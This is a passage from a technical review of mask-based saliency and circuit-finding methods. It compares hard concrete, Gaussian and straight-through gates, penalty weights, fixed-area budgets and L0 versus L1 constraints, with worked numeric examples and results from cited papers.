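4. Clip it to the range from 0 to 1: z = min(1, max(0, t)).

The first two steps give the binary concrete distribution, whose samples can come close to 0 and 1 but never reach them. Stretching moves part of the distribution past each end, and clipping sets those values to exactly 0 or 1. Louizos and colleagues set β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1. If log α = 0, a draw of u = 0.1 gives s = 0.036, which stretches to −0.057 and clips to 0. A draw of u = 0.3 gives a gate of 0.16, and u = 0.9 gives a gate of 1. All the randomness is in u, so for a given draw the gate is a deterministic function of log α and the gradient can pass through it.

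The probability that the gate is on follows from these steps. The gate is nonzero when t > 0, which means s > −γ/(ζ − γ). Taking log-odds on both sides turns this into log(s/(1 − s)) > log(−γ/ζ). By step 2, the log-odds of s are (log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β, so the condition becomes

log u − log(1 − u) > β·log(−γ/ζ) − log α

For a uniform u, the left side exceeds any number c with probability σ(−c). Therefore

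P(z ≠ 0) = σ(log α − β·log(−γ/ζ))

With the settings above, β·log(−γ/ζ) is (2/3)·log(1/11), or about −1.60. The probability that a gate is nonzero is σ(1.60) ≈ 0.83 at log α = 0 and σ(−1.40) ≈ 0.20 at log α = −3. The expected L0 norm is the sum of these probabilities over all gates.

| log α | P(z = 0) | P(0 < z < 1) | P(z = 1) | Fixed gate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 |
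| −1 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1 |

For the last column, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise after training and clip σ(log α)·(ζ − γ) + γ to [0, 1].

The penalty depends only on the probability of a nonzero gate, so a gate that tends to land at 0.3 is penalized as much as one that tends to land at 1. The prediction term gives log α a gradient only when a draw lands strictly between 0 and 1, because clipping is flat elsewhere. At log α = −3, this happens in about one draw in five.

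### DiffMask: gates that a network predicts

DiffMask, De Cao and colleagues' method for text models, builds on these gates. Other researchers had already put similar gates into classifiers that select their own evidence, but DiffMask explains a model that is already trained.

DiffMask changes the distribution so that it has a point mass only at 0. The stretched interval runs from −0.2 to 1.0 instead of −0.1 to 1.1, so no draws exceed 1. De Cao and colleagues regard any nonzero value as a leak, so a gate of exactly 1 has no special role. At their lower temperature of 0.2, the formula above gives a probability of about 0.58 that a gate with log α = 0 is on, and about 38% of its draws lie above 0.9. Training starts with log α near 5, where almost every gate is on, because a new gate predictor has not yet learned what can be removed.

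The objective minimises the expected L0 norm subject to a limit on how much the model's output may change, for example a KL divergence of 0.5 in the sentiment experiments. Instead of a fixed penalty weight, it uses a multiplier on the prediction term to enforce the limit. The multiplier grows while the divergence is above the limit and shrinks while the divergence is below it.

For each layer of the model, DiffMask uses a small network that takes the model's internal vectors as input and samples a gate value for every word. A word's mask value is the product of its gate values up to a chosen layer, so a single zero removes the word. DiffMask replaces removed words with a vector learned during training, because a vector of zeros might itself carry information for the model.

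To test the gates on their own, De Cao and colleagues switched the predictor off and fitted separate gates to each sentence. They used sentences of up to 25 words, short enough for an exact search to find the smallest sufficient set of words. The hard concrete gates found an optimal mask for 33% of the sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE with a running average subtracted from its score. The two methods kept similar numbers of words. This is the most direct evidence that the relaxed gates search better than the noisier REINFORCE estimator, although sentences have far fewer elements than images.

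With the predictor, DiffMask masked 46% of the input tokens of a BERT sentiment model, while the model's F1 score changed only from 37.9% to 38.3%. When the predictor was removed, DiffMask masked every internal vector at every layer, because it could learn a replacement for the masked vectors that produced the right output for the one sentence being explained. This met the constraint with an expected count of zero open gates, but left the explanation empty.

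### VISION DIFFMASK: gates on image patches

Vision transformers cut a picture into square patches and process them much as a text model processes words, so *VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos et al., 2023) places the same gates on patches. Each patch has 14 gates, and their product is its mask value. If each gate were on independently with probability 0.9, the patch would survive only 23% of the time, so the method sets the starting values to turn off about 30% of the patches. It also learns the fill for masked patches, because a transformer treats a black patch as information.

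The first test of VISION DIFFMASK used a transformer that counts the red patches in a three-by-three grid with 100% accuracy. The red patches alone are enough to get the count, and so are the other patches alone. In the published examples, VISION DIFFMASK always selected one of these two sets, while three other methods sometimes mixed them. The test is small, but the correct selections are known, which is not the case for photographs.

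After training, Nalmpantis and colleagues replace the random draws with the expected value of each gate and interpolate between patches to get a map for the whole picture. They expected a smoother map, but the values collapsed into a nearly binary division between relevant and irrelevant patches. On the CIFAR-10 dataset of small pictures, this helped in one removal test and hurt in another:

| Method | Least important first: area under accuracy curve (higher is better) | Most important first: area under accuracy curve (lower is better) |
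|---|---|---|
| VISION DIFFMASK | 21.8 | 12.9 |
| Attention rollout | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 17.1 | 9.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.7 | 12.6 |

The map separates object from background well, so the classifier keeps working as the background disappears. It hardly ranks the patches within the object, so removing the most important patches first starts at a more or less arbitrary place. An L0 penalty doesn't encourage a ranking, because every patch the mask keeps adds the same amount to the penalty. The maps also sometimes left out smooth parts of the main object and kept secondary objects, such as the rider of a horse.

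### Gaussian gates

Clipping works with other kinds of noise too. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) uses

z = min(1, max(0, μ + ε))

where μ is trainable and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. (Here σ is a number, not the sigmoid.) The gate is on when μ + ε is positive, which has probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the gate is 0 in 16% of draws, 1 in another 16% and between them in the remaining 68%, almost the same split as a hard concrete gate at log α = 0.

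Intermediate values drawn from the hard concrete gate tend to fall near 0 or 1, while those from the Gaussian gate cluster around 0.5. For this reason, Louizos and colleagues considered Gaussian noise a poor approximation of a binary choice. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* argues, however, that the hard concrete distribution's heavier-tailed noise makes the gradients more variable and the selected features less consistent.

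One of the paper's experiments compared the two types of gate in networks trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, with both penalties tuned to keep about six pixels. Over 20 random starts, the number of selected pixels had a variance of 1 with Gaussian gates and 3.8 with hard concrete gates. Test accuracy was similar, at 92.4% and 91.7%. The Gaussian gates also selected much the same pixels each time, while the hard concrete selections varied more.

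The paper points out that such instability matters little when shrinking a network, since any sufficiently sparse network will do. It matters a great deal for an explanation, which consists entirely of the elements it selects. However, the comparison uses gates that select one set of pixels for a whole dataset and are trained alongside the classifier. It does not measure how stable the two gates are when they explain single predictions of a fixed model.

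Another experiment isolates the effect of the noise in a linear regression where the task is to find 10 informative features among 64. Without noise, the Gaussian gate is an ordinary concave surrogate, with penalty Φ(μ/0.5) and mask value μ clipped to the range from 0 to 1. This surrogate needed fewer data points than L1 to find all the right features, and adding the noise back reduced the number further. In the noiseless version, a feature whose gate reached zero early in training never returned, because clipping had removed its gradient. Noise occasionally made such a gate positive again, and in the paper's example it recovered after about 4,000 passes through the data. Noise in the gradient is therefore partly useful, because it lets the search escape some of the local minima that a fixed concave penalty creates.

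Later papers kept the formula and changed what controls the gates. In *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023), a network predicts μ from context, so the selected features can differ between cases. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for predicting survival times, draws one set of gates for each batch of patients, because its goal is to find features that matter across the population.

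### Straight-through estimators

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the straight-through estimator, which *EXP-CAM* applies to pixels, takes the form

m = hard(s) + s − stopgrad(s)

Here s is a soft score and hard(s) is 0 or 1. Stopgrad returns its input unchanged but has a gradient of zero. The last two terms cancel when the model runs, so the mask is exactly binary, but its gradient is that of s. The paper selects attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Its hard function keeps the k highest scores, which fixes the L0 norm at k and makes a penalty unnecessary. The paper also lowers the temperature of the soft scores from 1.0 to 0.1, which pushes them closer to 0 or 1.

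The gradient is biased. Suppose a pixel again has benefit 1 − exp(−5m), with a threshold of 0.5 on its soft score and a penalty of 0.5 per unit of that score. Keeping the pixel gives a benefit of 0.99, well above the penalty. But when the pixel is on, the estimator uses the slope of the benefit at m = 1, which is only 0.03, so the penalty pushes the score down. Once the score drops below the threshold, the estimator uses the slope at m = 0, which is 5, and the score rises again. The score oscillates around the threshold, and whether the pixel ends up in the explanation depends on when the search stops. Hard concrete and Gaussian gates are less prone to this problem because they also sample the slope at intermediate values of m. The slope averaged evenly from 0 to 1 equals the pixel's benefit of 0.99.

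An invented slope is sometimes better justified. Sparse autoencoders can use a threshold θ below which a feature counts as inactive. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trains such autoencoders on medical text, gives the step a slope of −1/ε with respect to θ when a feature's value lies within ε/2 of the threshold, and zero elsewhere. This slope is artificial for any single value, but its average over many values estimates how fast the share of active features changes as the threshold rises. If 20 of 1,000 values lie in a window of width 0.1 around the threshold, the average slope is −20/(1,000·0.1) = −0.2. A mask for one picture has only one score per pixel, so there is no such average to take unless the method adds noise.

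Researchers now use straight-through masks on a large scale to find circuits, small parts of a network that suffice for a task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) run language models with a step function on each internal node and use the derivative of a sigmoid for the gradient. They minimise the task loss together with the size of the circuit. The search finds compact circuits but leaves in a few nodes with almost no effect on the task. Gao and colleagues removed these by hand from the circuits they studied closely.

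*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) does the same for a vision transformer with 74,160 nodes. Its size penalty sums σ(m) over all nodes, where m is a node's score and a node is on if m is positive. A node with a score of −1 is off but still adds 0.27 to the penalty, and a node with a score of 1 is on but adds only 0.73, so the sum only roughly approximates the number of nodes that are on. Two identical runs differed in about 3% of the node decisions because arithmetic on graphics processors is not exactly repeatable. Nodes close to the threshold would be the most sensitive to these small differences.

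Straight-through gradients can also be combined with random gates. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) penalises the sum of the gate probabilities, runs the network with random 0/1 gates, and sends the gradient through a relaxed version of the gates. Every gate is then fully open or fully closed when the network runs, but the gradient is noisy and biased.

### The gap between training and use

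The methods differ in how accurate and how noisy their gradients are, and in how much the mask changes once training ends.

| Method | Mask during training | Gradient | Noise | Change at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave surrogate | Soft | Exact for the soft mask | None | Rounding of values between 0 and 1 |
| 0/1 gates with REINFORCE | Random, binary | Correct on average | High | Random to fixed |
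| Hard concrete or Gaussian gates | Random, partly soft | Correct on average for the relaxed gates | Moderate | Random to fixed, plus any rounding |
| Straight-through without sampling | Fixed, binary | Biased | None | None |

The difference between the random masks used in training and the fixed mask used afterwards can be large. With the usual hard concrete settings, the fixed gate is zero whenever log α is below −2.4, which means the gate was on during training with a probability of less than 0.31. A hundred gates at log α = −3 therefore have an expected L0 norm of 20 during training but an L0 norm of 0 once fixed. If any one of those hundred pixels is enough for the prediction, nearly every random mask would preserve it, but the fixed mask would destroy it. The cut-off is higher for Gaussian gates. Their fixed value is μ clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so every gate that is on less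 than half the time becomes zero.

Training for longer usually narrows the gap, as the gates move towards 0 or 1. In *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates*, all the fixed gates converged to one of these values on artificial data. When the signal was weak, training that long could make the model overfit, so the paper recommends stopping early and applying a cut-off such as 0.5. *Learnable Sparsity for Vision Generative Models* (2024), which uses hard concrete gates to prune image generators, chooses its cut-off after training to reach a desired level of sparsity. The cut-off then sets the size of the final mask, and the L0 penalty affects it only indirectly.

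Bushnaq and colleagues measured the gap for their language model. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on new text, where lower is better. With random masks like those used in training, the loss is 2.84. With fixed masks, it is 2.94 when the mask keeps exactly the subcomponents with nonzero importance, 2.99 when the importances themselves are the mask, and 3.02 when the mask keeps only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5. Fixed masks do worse here partly because they completely remove subcomponents with zero importance, while the random masks leave them half present on average.

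They could have closed the gap by including the fixed masks in the training loss, and they report that this makes almost perfect reconstruction trivial. They decided against it because the decomposition could then fit the one mask on which it is judged without capturing more of the original computation. The same caution applies to a straight-through mask for a picture. The search optimises the same mask it reports, so there is no gap to close, but a good score on that mask is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the selected pixels.

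## Choosing the penalty weight, or fixing the mask's size instead

The weight λ on the size term determines how large a drop in the model's score is acceptable for a given reduction in the mask's size. If size means the share of the picture kept, then with λ = 1, removing another 1% of the picture improves the objective whenever it lowers the score by less than 0.01. The user sets one λ for all pictures, but some pictures have their evidence in a few pixels and others have it spread widely, so the same λ gives masks of very different sizes.

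Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, and keeping the best k of them gives a score of 1 − exp(−k/s), where a larger s means more widely spread evidence. The next pixel adds exp(−k/s)/s to the score and λ/10,000 to the penalty. The best mask therefore keeps

k = s·ln(10,000/(λs))

pixels, or none if this number is negative.

| λ | Share kept, s = 100 | Score, s = 100 | Share kept, s = 2,000 | Score, s = 2,000 |
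|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.995 | 46% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 4.6% | 0.99 | 32% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.96 | 4.5% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.95 | 0% | 0 |

At λ = 5, the picture with compact evidence keeps a score of 0.95, while the other picture's mask is empty. For the second picture to reach 0.95 as well, λ must be twenty times smaller, at 0.25. The right weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If a network's scores are twice as large, the weight must be doubled to get the same mask.

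*EXP-CAM*'s examples show a similar range on photographs. Heavy weights on size and total variation left only a small discriminative region, while lighter weights let the mask cover more of a dog. Without the size term, the mask covered the whole object. A reader who sees only one of these masks cannot tell how much of its size is due to the classifier and how much to the weights.

### Searching for a weight

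The simplest remedy is to try several weights. A larger weight never makes the best mask larger. To see this, write P for the prediction term and S for the size, and let m be the best mask at λ and m′ the best at a larger weight λ′. Then

P(m) + λS(m) ≤ P(m′) + λS(m′)

P(m′) + λ′S(m′) ≤ P(m) + λ′S(m)

Adding the two lines gives (λ′ − λ)·(S(m′) − S(m)) ≤ 0, so m′ is no larger than m. In principle, a user can therefore find a weight that gives the desired mask size by bisection, raising the weight when the mask is too large and lowering it when the mask is too small.

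*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, uses this procedure to show how laborious tuning a penalty can be. It prunes a network with hard concrete gates, aiming for 50% of the weights to be active, and searches for λ between 0.001 and 1 on a logarithmic scale until the result is within one percentage point of the target. Each trial trains the network for 150 epochs. When the mask is for a single picture, each trial requires a complete mask search. Gradient descent may also stop at a poor local optimum, and then the mask's size may not fall steadily as λ rises.

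Some mask sizes can't be reached with any penalty weight. In the earlier 100-pixel picture, 20 pixels score 0.93 and the empty mask scores 0.01. If the best 5-pixel mask scores only 0.20, then at λ = 4.6 the 20-pixel mask and the empty mask both have a total of 0.99, and the 5-pixel mask has 1.03. The 20-pixel mask has the lowest total below 4.6 and the empty mask has the lowest above it, so a sweep over λ jumps from 20 pixels to none. This can happen when pixels are useful only in combination. A search with the size fixed at 5 pixels can still return the 5-pixel mask.

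*GraSS* (2025) has a related limitation when it selects gradient entries to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. An L1 penalty cannot guarantee that exactly k mask values end above 0.5, so the user has to take the k largest. That selection may be poor if the values are far from both 0 and 1.

The search can also adjust the weight itself. *ConSA* (2026) learns which parts of a language model should use full attention, with a target share ρ. If ρ̂ is the expected share at the moment, its constraint term is

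λ·(ρ̂ − ρ) + φ·(ρ̂ − ρ)²

The mask parameters minimise this term while the multipliers λ and φ maximise it, so the penalty grows for as long as the share misses its target. The term oscillated at first, but in a model with 1.7 billion parameters it came close to zero within 1,000 steps. DiffMask instead uses its multiplier to limit the change in the model's output and lets the mask's size vary.

### Delaying a penalty

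A penalty that is useful at the end of a search can do harm at the beginning. The binarising term m − m², for example, pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, before the search has found out which pixels matter. *Understanding Deep Architectures by Visual Summaries* (Godi, Carletti and colleagues, 2018) therefore leaves it out for the first 300 steps and then gives it a weight of 2 for another 150. With the L1 weight of 0.01 in the published formula, the two penalties together push values above about 0.5025 towards 1 and values below it towards 0, so the second phase resembles rounding, except that the prediction term can still correct it.

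The correction seems to matter. Godi and colleagues compared their deletion masks, made with the delayed penalty, with the smooth masks of Fong and Vedaldi's method, both as produced and thresholded to equal size. The average drop in the class score was 99.96% for the delayed penalty, 99.74% for the smooth masks and 97.70% for the thresholded ones. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the delay, because the weight on total variation also rises from 0.0001 to 1 at step 300 and the comparison includes no run with the binarising term on from the start.

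### Applying L1 only when the mask works

The conditional L1 penalty described earlier also protects the prediction, because it applies only while the mask has the wanted effect on the classifier's label. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) proposed it for deletion masks in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, and Phang, Park and Geras (2020) extended it to preservation masks in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*.

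For the two pictures above with λ = 5, ordinary L1 empties the mask for the picture with s = 2,000. If the classifier loses the label when the score falls below 0.5, the conditional rule lets this mask shrink only to about 14% of the picture, where the label is about to change. The penalty then switches off, and the prediction term makes the mask grow again. The mask for the other picture stays at 3.0% because its score never falls below 0.5. The rule prevents the empty mask, but it leaves the first picture with a score near 0.5, barely enough to keep the label.

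The user still has to choose λ. Żołna and colleagues set it so that the mask marks about 50% of the pixels in each image. They rejected an earlier scheme that adapts the weight automatically, because it gave them no control over the average mask size. Their preliminary experiments also suggested that the conditional rule avoids problems with small objects. Half the image is a reasonable target for their purpose, which is to mark everything that any classifier could use, but it is far too much when the goal is to find the smallest region that is enough for one particular classifier.

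Phang and colleagues searched over the weights at random and found that tuning the preservation and deletion penalties separately helped greatly. For their preferred pair of objectives and a fixed classifier, the best weights were 1 for preservation and 10 for deletion. They chose the weights by localisation error, which compares a box around the mask with a hand-drawn box around the object. This criterion favours masks as large as the object, even if the classifier needs only part of it.

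### Better starting masks

The final mask also depends on where the search begins. Image methods often start with all ones, and time-series methods with 0.5 everywhere. Uendes, Yu and Hoogendoorn (2025), in *Start Smart*, propose a starting mask called StartGrad, which they build from the classifier's gradients:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's probability at every pixel and take its absolute value. For a colour picture, use the largest value among the three channels.
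2. Rank the pixels by this value.
3. Use the rank, as a fraction, for the starting mask value. A pixel whose gradient is larger than that of 90% of the others starts at 0.9.

Because a few gradients are very large and most are tiny, dividing by the largest gradient instead of using ranks would start nearly every pixel close to 0.

StartGrad's values average 0.5, so its L1 penalty equals the expected penalty of a random start drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Uendes and colleagues prove that, on average, StartGrad changes the model's output no more than the random start does. The proof treats the model as linear around the original image, although a mask averaging 0.5 moves the input far from that image. They also prove that StartGrad beats the all-ones start when λ is above a small threshold. This second proof uses the halved L1 penalty, not the gradients, so it applies to the random start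 too.

StartGrad was tested on 500 ImageNet pictures with three mask methods. PixelMask applies an L1 penalty to an ordinary pixel mask. WaveletX and ShearletX mask the coefficients of wavelets and shearlets, small wave-like patterns that add up to the picture. The conciseness-preciseness score divides the share of the class probability kept by the share of the image content kept. The table gives StartGrad's median gain in this score over the all-ones start for a ResNet-18 classifier. For scale, it also gives StartGrad's average score over the middle half of the pictures.

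| Method | Gain at 50 steps | Gain at 100 steps | Gain at 300 steps | Score at 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelMask | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 66 |
| WaveletX | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 78 |
| ShearletX | 53 | 135 | 236 | 481 |

For PixelMask, only the gain at 50 steps was statistically significant. For ShearletX, StartGrad needed about 45 steps to match the average score that the all-ones start reached after 300, a speedup of 6.7. With a VGG-16 classifier, the speedup was about 9, and PixelMask's gain of 1.65 after 300 steps was also significant.

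The mask's starting values affect the result. When Uendes and colleagues shuffled the gradients in tests on WaveletX, StartGrad did about as well as a random start. They also tried reversing the ranking, so that pixels with large gradients started with low mask values, and the optimization never made up for the poor start. The starting values also affect the balance that λ is supposed to set. At the same λ, StartGrad's masks kept more of the class probability than masks started at random, but also more of the picture.

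The conciseness-preciseness score can compare starting masks at a fixed weight, but it is a poor way to choose the weight. Uendes and colleagues found that raising λ improved PixelMask's score for every starting mask. In the example with s = 100, λ = 5 keeps 3.0% of the picture with a class score of 0.95, which gives a ratio of 0.95/0.030, or about 32. At λ = 50 the mask keeps only 0.7%, and the ratio rises to 72 even though the class score drops to 0.5.

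### The sorted area loss

Fong and colleagues avoid choosing a penalty weight by fixing the mask's area. They search a family of smooth masks that keep a fraction *a* of the picture for the one with the highest score. The user only has to choose *a*, which is easy to interpret.

Fixing the sum of the mask values does not force each value to be 0 or 1. Take ten pixels and a target area of a = 0.3. The values 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 add up to 3, but so does a mask with three pixels at 1 and the rest at 0, so both have the same L1 norm. Counting the values close to 1 would distinguish the two masks, but a count has no useful gradient, and a smoothed count needs another setting for how close to 1 a value must be.

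Fong and colleagues sort the values instead. Let n be the number of pixels and k = an the number to keep. A mask that meets the budget exactly has k ones, at some set of positions T, and zeros elsewhere. The squared distance between m and such a mask is

(sum of all m²) + k − 2·(sum of m over T)

This is smallest when T contains the k largest values of m. Sorting finds the nearest valid mask without trying every T. Put the values of m in ascending order and compare them with a vector r that has (1 − a)n zeros followed by an ones:

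R(m) = ‖sort(m) − r‖²

For the ten pixels:

| Position after sorting | 1–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask value | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |

The loss is 0.40, compared with 0 for three full pixels. Its gradient pushes the values 0.2 and 0.4 toward 0 and the values 0.6 and 0.8 toward 1, so the loss makes the mask binary while holding it to the budget.

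The full objective, the score minus λ·R(m), again includes a weight, but λ only has to be large enough to enforce the budget. Beyond that point, Fong and colleagues expect it to have little effect on which mask the search finds. They start λ at 300 and double it after one third and two thirds of the 1,600 steps. *SSplain* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers of an eye disease, makes sparsity a hard constraint.

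A very large λ at the start could prevent the optimizer from changing which pixels it keeps. R is 0 for all 120 ways of keeping three pixels out of ten, so only the prediction term distinguishes between them. Exchanging one kept pixel for another in small steps takes both mask values through 0.5, where R is 0.5, and the penalty of 0.5λ may outweigh any improvement in the prediction term.

To choose the area a, Fong and colleagues run the search separately for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the picture and report the smallest area whose score matches that of the whole picture. They call this mask extremal, meaning that no smaller mask gives as high a response. An answer of 20% means only that the search failed at 10% and succeeded at 20%. If it failed at 10% because it reached a poor local optimum, 20% may not be the smallest area that works.

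The sweep is slow. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) found that it took almost six hours for 210 pictures with a VGG-16 classifier, or about 100 seconds per picture. Their own explainer network took 8 seconds for all 210, after up to 12 hours of training.

### Upper and lower bounds on the area

The sorted loss penalises a mask for being too small as much as for being too large. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (*Disentangling Where and When*, 2026) object that an explanation should be allowed to use less than its budget. They explain video classifiers with one mask for pixels and another for frames, and prove that this symmetric loss forces a mask to fill its budget as λ grows.

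The proof compares two gradients. Suppose the loss is the mean squared difference over N elements, and let d be the distance between the sorted mask and its target. The penalty's gradient then has length 2λd/N. Where the search comes to rest inside the allowed range, this must equal the length of the prediction term's gradient, which is at most some number L. So d is at most LN/(2λ), and the gap between the mask's area and its budget is at most

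L√N/(2λ)

Doubling λ halves this limit, whatever the picture contains.

Vasu and colleagues therefore penalise only the sorted values that exceed their targets. On two sets of kitchen videos, the resulting pixel masks were about five times smaller than the budget, whereas masks found with the symmetric loss filled it. However, the one-sided loss no longer discourages dimming within the budget. In the ten-pixel example, three pixels at 0.3 now incur no penalty. To push the values towards 0 and 1, they use a sigmoid that becomes steeper during the search. The one-sided loss also does not favour the smallest sufficient mask, since it penalises no mask within the budget. How far the final mask falls below the budget depends on the other loss terms and the starting mask.

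Stalder and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum area, because a single explainer network has to handle objects of many sizes. They sort the mask values in descending order and add up two kinds of error: how far the largest values, up to the minimum area, fall short of 1, and how far the values beyond the maximum area exceed 0. They divide the sum by the number of pixels and add the mask's average value, which is an ordinary L1 term. For ten pixels, a minimum of 20%, a maximum of 50% and a picture with one label, binary masks get these penalties:

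| Pixels kept | Average | Bound term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The first two pixels add nothing, the next three add 0.1 each, and any further pixel adds 0.2. Both bounds are therefore soft. An empty mask is still allowed, but shrinking the mask below 20% no longer lowers the penalty. The bounds discourage dimming, since ten pixels at 0.3 have a total of 0.59, compared with 0.30 for three full pixels.

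Stalder and colleagues report tight masks on objects of different sizes. They credit the area terms together with a term that makes the classifier uncertain about the removed part, so we can't tell from this result what the bounds achieve alone.

### What a budget leaves open

With a fixed budget, every mask has the same size and the scores vary instead. In the earlier example, a budget of 5% gives a score of 0.99 when s = 100 but only 0.22 when s = 2,000. A budget of 46% raises the second score to 0.90, but most of the pixels in the first picture's mask then add almost nothing to its score. A reader cannot tell these pixels from the ones that matter, because they all have the value 1.

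A mask can keep a small share of the image and still keep all of the evidence. Formby and colleagues had this problem with their target distribution on medical scans, and it also affects budgets. If 60% of a scan is black background, a mask with a budget of 40% can keep all of the tissue and exclude nothing of interest.

Fong and colleagues optimise the mask for each area budget independently, so the 5% mask need not lie inside the 10% mask. For a test that needs a ranking of the pixels, they add up the masks for four areas and blur the sum. A pixel then ranks high if it appears in many of the masks, but this ranking is easy to interpret only if the smaller masks lie inside the larger ones.

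They also checked whether larger masks score higher. This held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images at all tested areas below the smallest sufficient one. Images whose smallest sufficient area is 5% or 10% pass automatically, because they don't have two smaller areas to compare. A score that rises with area also doesn't show that each mask contains the smaller ones.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) directly measured nesting in masks on the components of language models. It trained masks with two existing methods, DBM and Node Pruning, at several sparsity levels and calculated how much of each smaller selection reappeared in the larger ones. The average was 97% for DBM and 90% for Node Pruning. The paper's own method enforces a nested order.

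Masks that are not nested can still be correct. Suppose region A alone scores 0.6, regions B and C score 0.3 each, B and C together score 0.9, and A with either of them scores 0.7. The best single region is A, and the best pair is B and C. A method that enforces nesting must either keep A in the pair, which then scores 0.7 instead of 0.9, or start with B or C, which scores 0.3 instead of 0.6.

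## L0, L1 and fixed budgets in direct comparisons

Replacing a size penalty with a budget on the same measure of size does not change which mask is best at a given size. Suppose m minimises P + λS, where P is the prediction term and S is the size. If another mask were no larger and had a lower P, its total would be lower, which contradicts the choice of m. So m is also the best mask under a budget of S(m). If a budget beats a penalty in an experiment, the cause must be something else, such as the mask sizes compared, the starting mask or the search algorithm. Replacing L1 with L0, however, can change the best mask, because it removes the incentive to dim elements.

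### L0 and L1 budgets on retinal images

*SSplain* compares L0 and L1 constraints within one method. It explains a classifier that grades retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retinal blood vessels in premature babies. The input is an image of only the vessels on a black background. The method minimises the classification loss plus λ·TV(m), subject to a limit on either the number of nonzero mask values (L0) or their sum (L1). It fills removed pixels with black and allows only vessel pixels in the mask.

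Gradient descent cannot handle a limit on a count, so *SSplain* uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). ADMM works with the mask m and two copies of it. The copy m1 must meet the size limit, and the copy m2 must have values between 0 and 1. Two further arrays, u1 and u2, accumulate the differences between the mask and its copies. Each round has three steps:

1. Improve m by gradient descent on the loss, plus λ·TV(m), plus (ρ/2)·(‖m − m1 + u1‖² + ‖m − m2 + u2‖²).
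2. Replace m1 with the mask nearest to m + u1 that meets the size limit, and m2 with m + u2 clipped to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Add ρ(m − m1) to u1 and ρ(m − m2) to u2, so that a lasting difference pulls harder in the next round.

The second step is a projection, which is easy to compute for both norms. With an L0 limit of α, the nearest mask keeps the α largest values and sets the rest to zero. With an L1 limit, the projection subtracts the same amount from every value, stopping at zero, until the sum meets the limit. For the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, an L0 limit of 2 gives 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0. An L1 limit of 1.6 gives 0.75, 0.55, 0.25 and 0.05, which have the same sum but are all nonzero.

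The experiment used 100 test images, 50 rounds of ADMM and a limit of half the nonzero pixels in each image. The L0 version matched or slightly outperformed the L1 version on every measure, including insertion and deletion, and the maps showed no significant visible difference. Both versions outperformed nine other explanation methods.

This is weak evidence that the choice of norm does not matter, because the L1 limit depended on the L0 limit. To make the two comparable, *SSplain* resets the L1 limit in every round to the sum of the α largest values. In the example, that sum is 1.6 at first. If the method projected the result again, the new limit would be 0.75 + 0.55 = 1.3, and with further repeats the values would approach 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0. The limit stops tightening only when no more than α values are nonzero, which is the L0 condition. The gradient steps between projections complicate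 this, but the reset still pushes the L1 version towards the same pixels in the same order. Insertion and deletion scores depend only on that order, so the lower values would hardly affect them.

The comparison also used a generous limit of 50% of the vessel pixels. A limit of 10% would be a harder test of the choice of norm, but only the L0 version was tested at other limits. Its insertion and deletion results were worse at 25%, 12.5% and 10% than at 50%. Part of that drop may come from the tests, which rank every pixel by its mask value, because a strict limit pushes most of those values towards zero and leaves little difference between them.

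An ablation of the L0 version switched the size limit and total variation on and off. Using both gave the best insertion and deletion results and the largest connected pieces of vessel. Total variation favours connected masks by design, so the insertion and deletion results are more informative.

Starting the mask from the brightness of the vessels gave better results on every measure than starting it from all ones, even though the all-ones search ran for 400 rounds instead of 50. The masks from the all-ones search were also less sparse and less smooth.

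In one comparison, *SSplain* and the fixed-area method of Fong and colleagues both started from a mask of all ones, had a target area of 5% and could select background pixels. In the published examples, the L0 masks stayed on the vessels, while the fixed-area masks included background. This may be because the sorted area loss penalises a mask that does not fill its budget, and with a black fill, keeping a black pixel leaves the classifier's input unchanged. However, the methods also use different smoothing and search algorithms. In the main experiment, *SSplain* took about 30 seconds per retinal image and the fixed-area method about 222.

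### One budget or many

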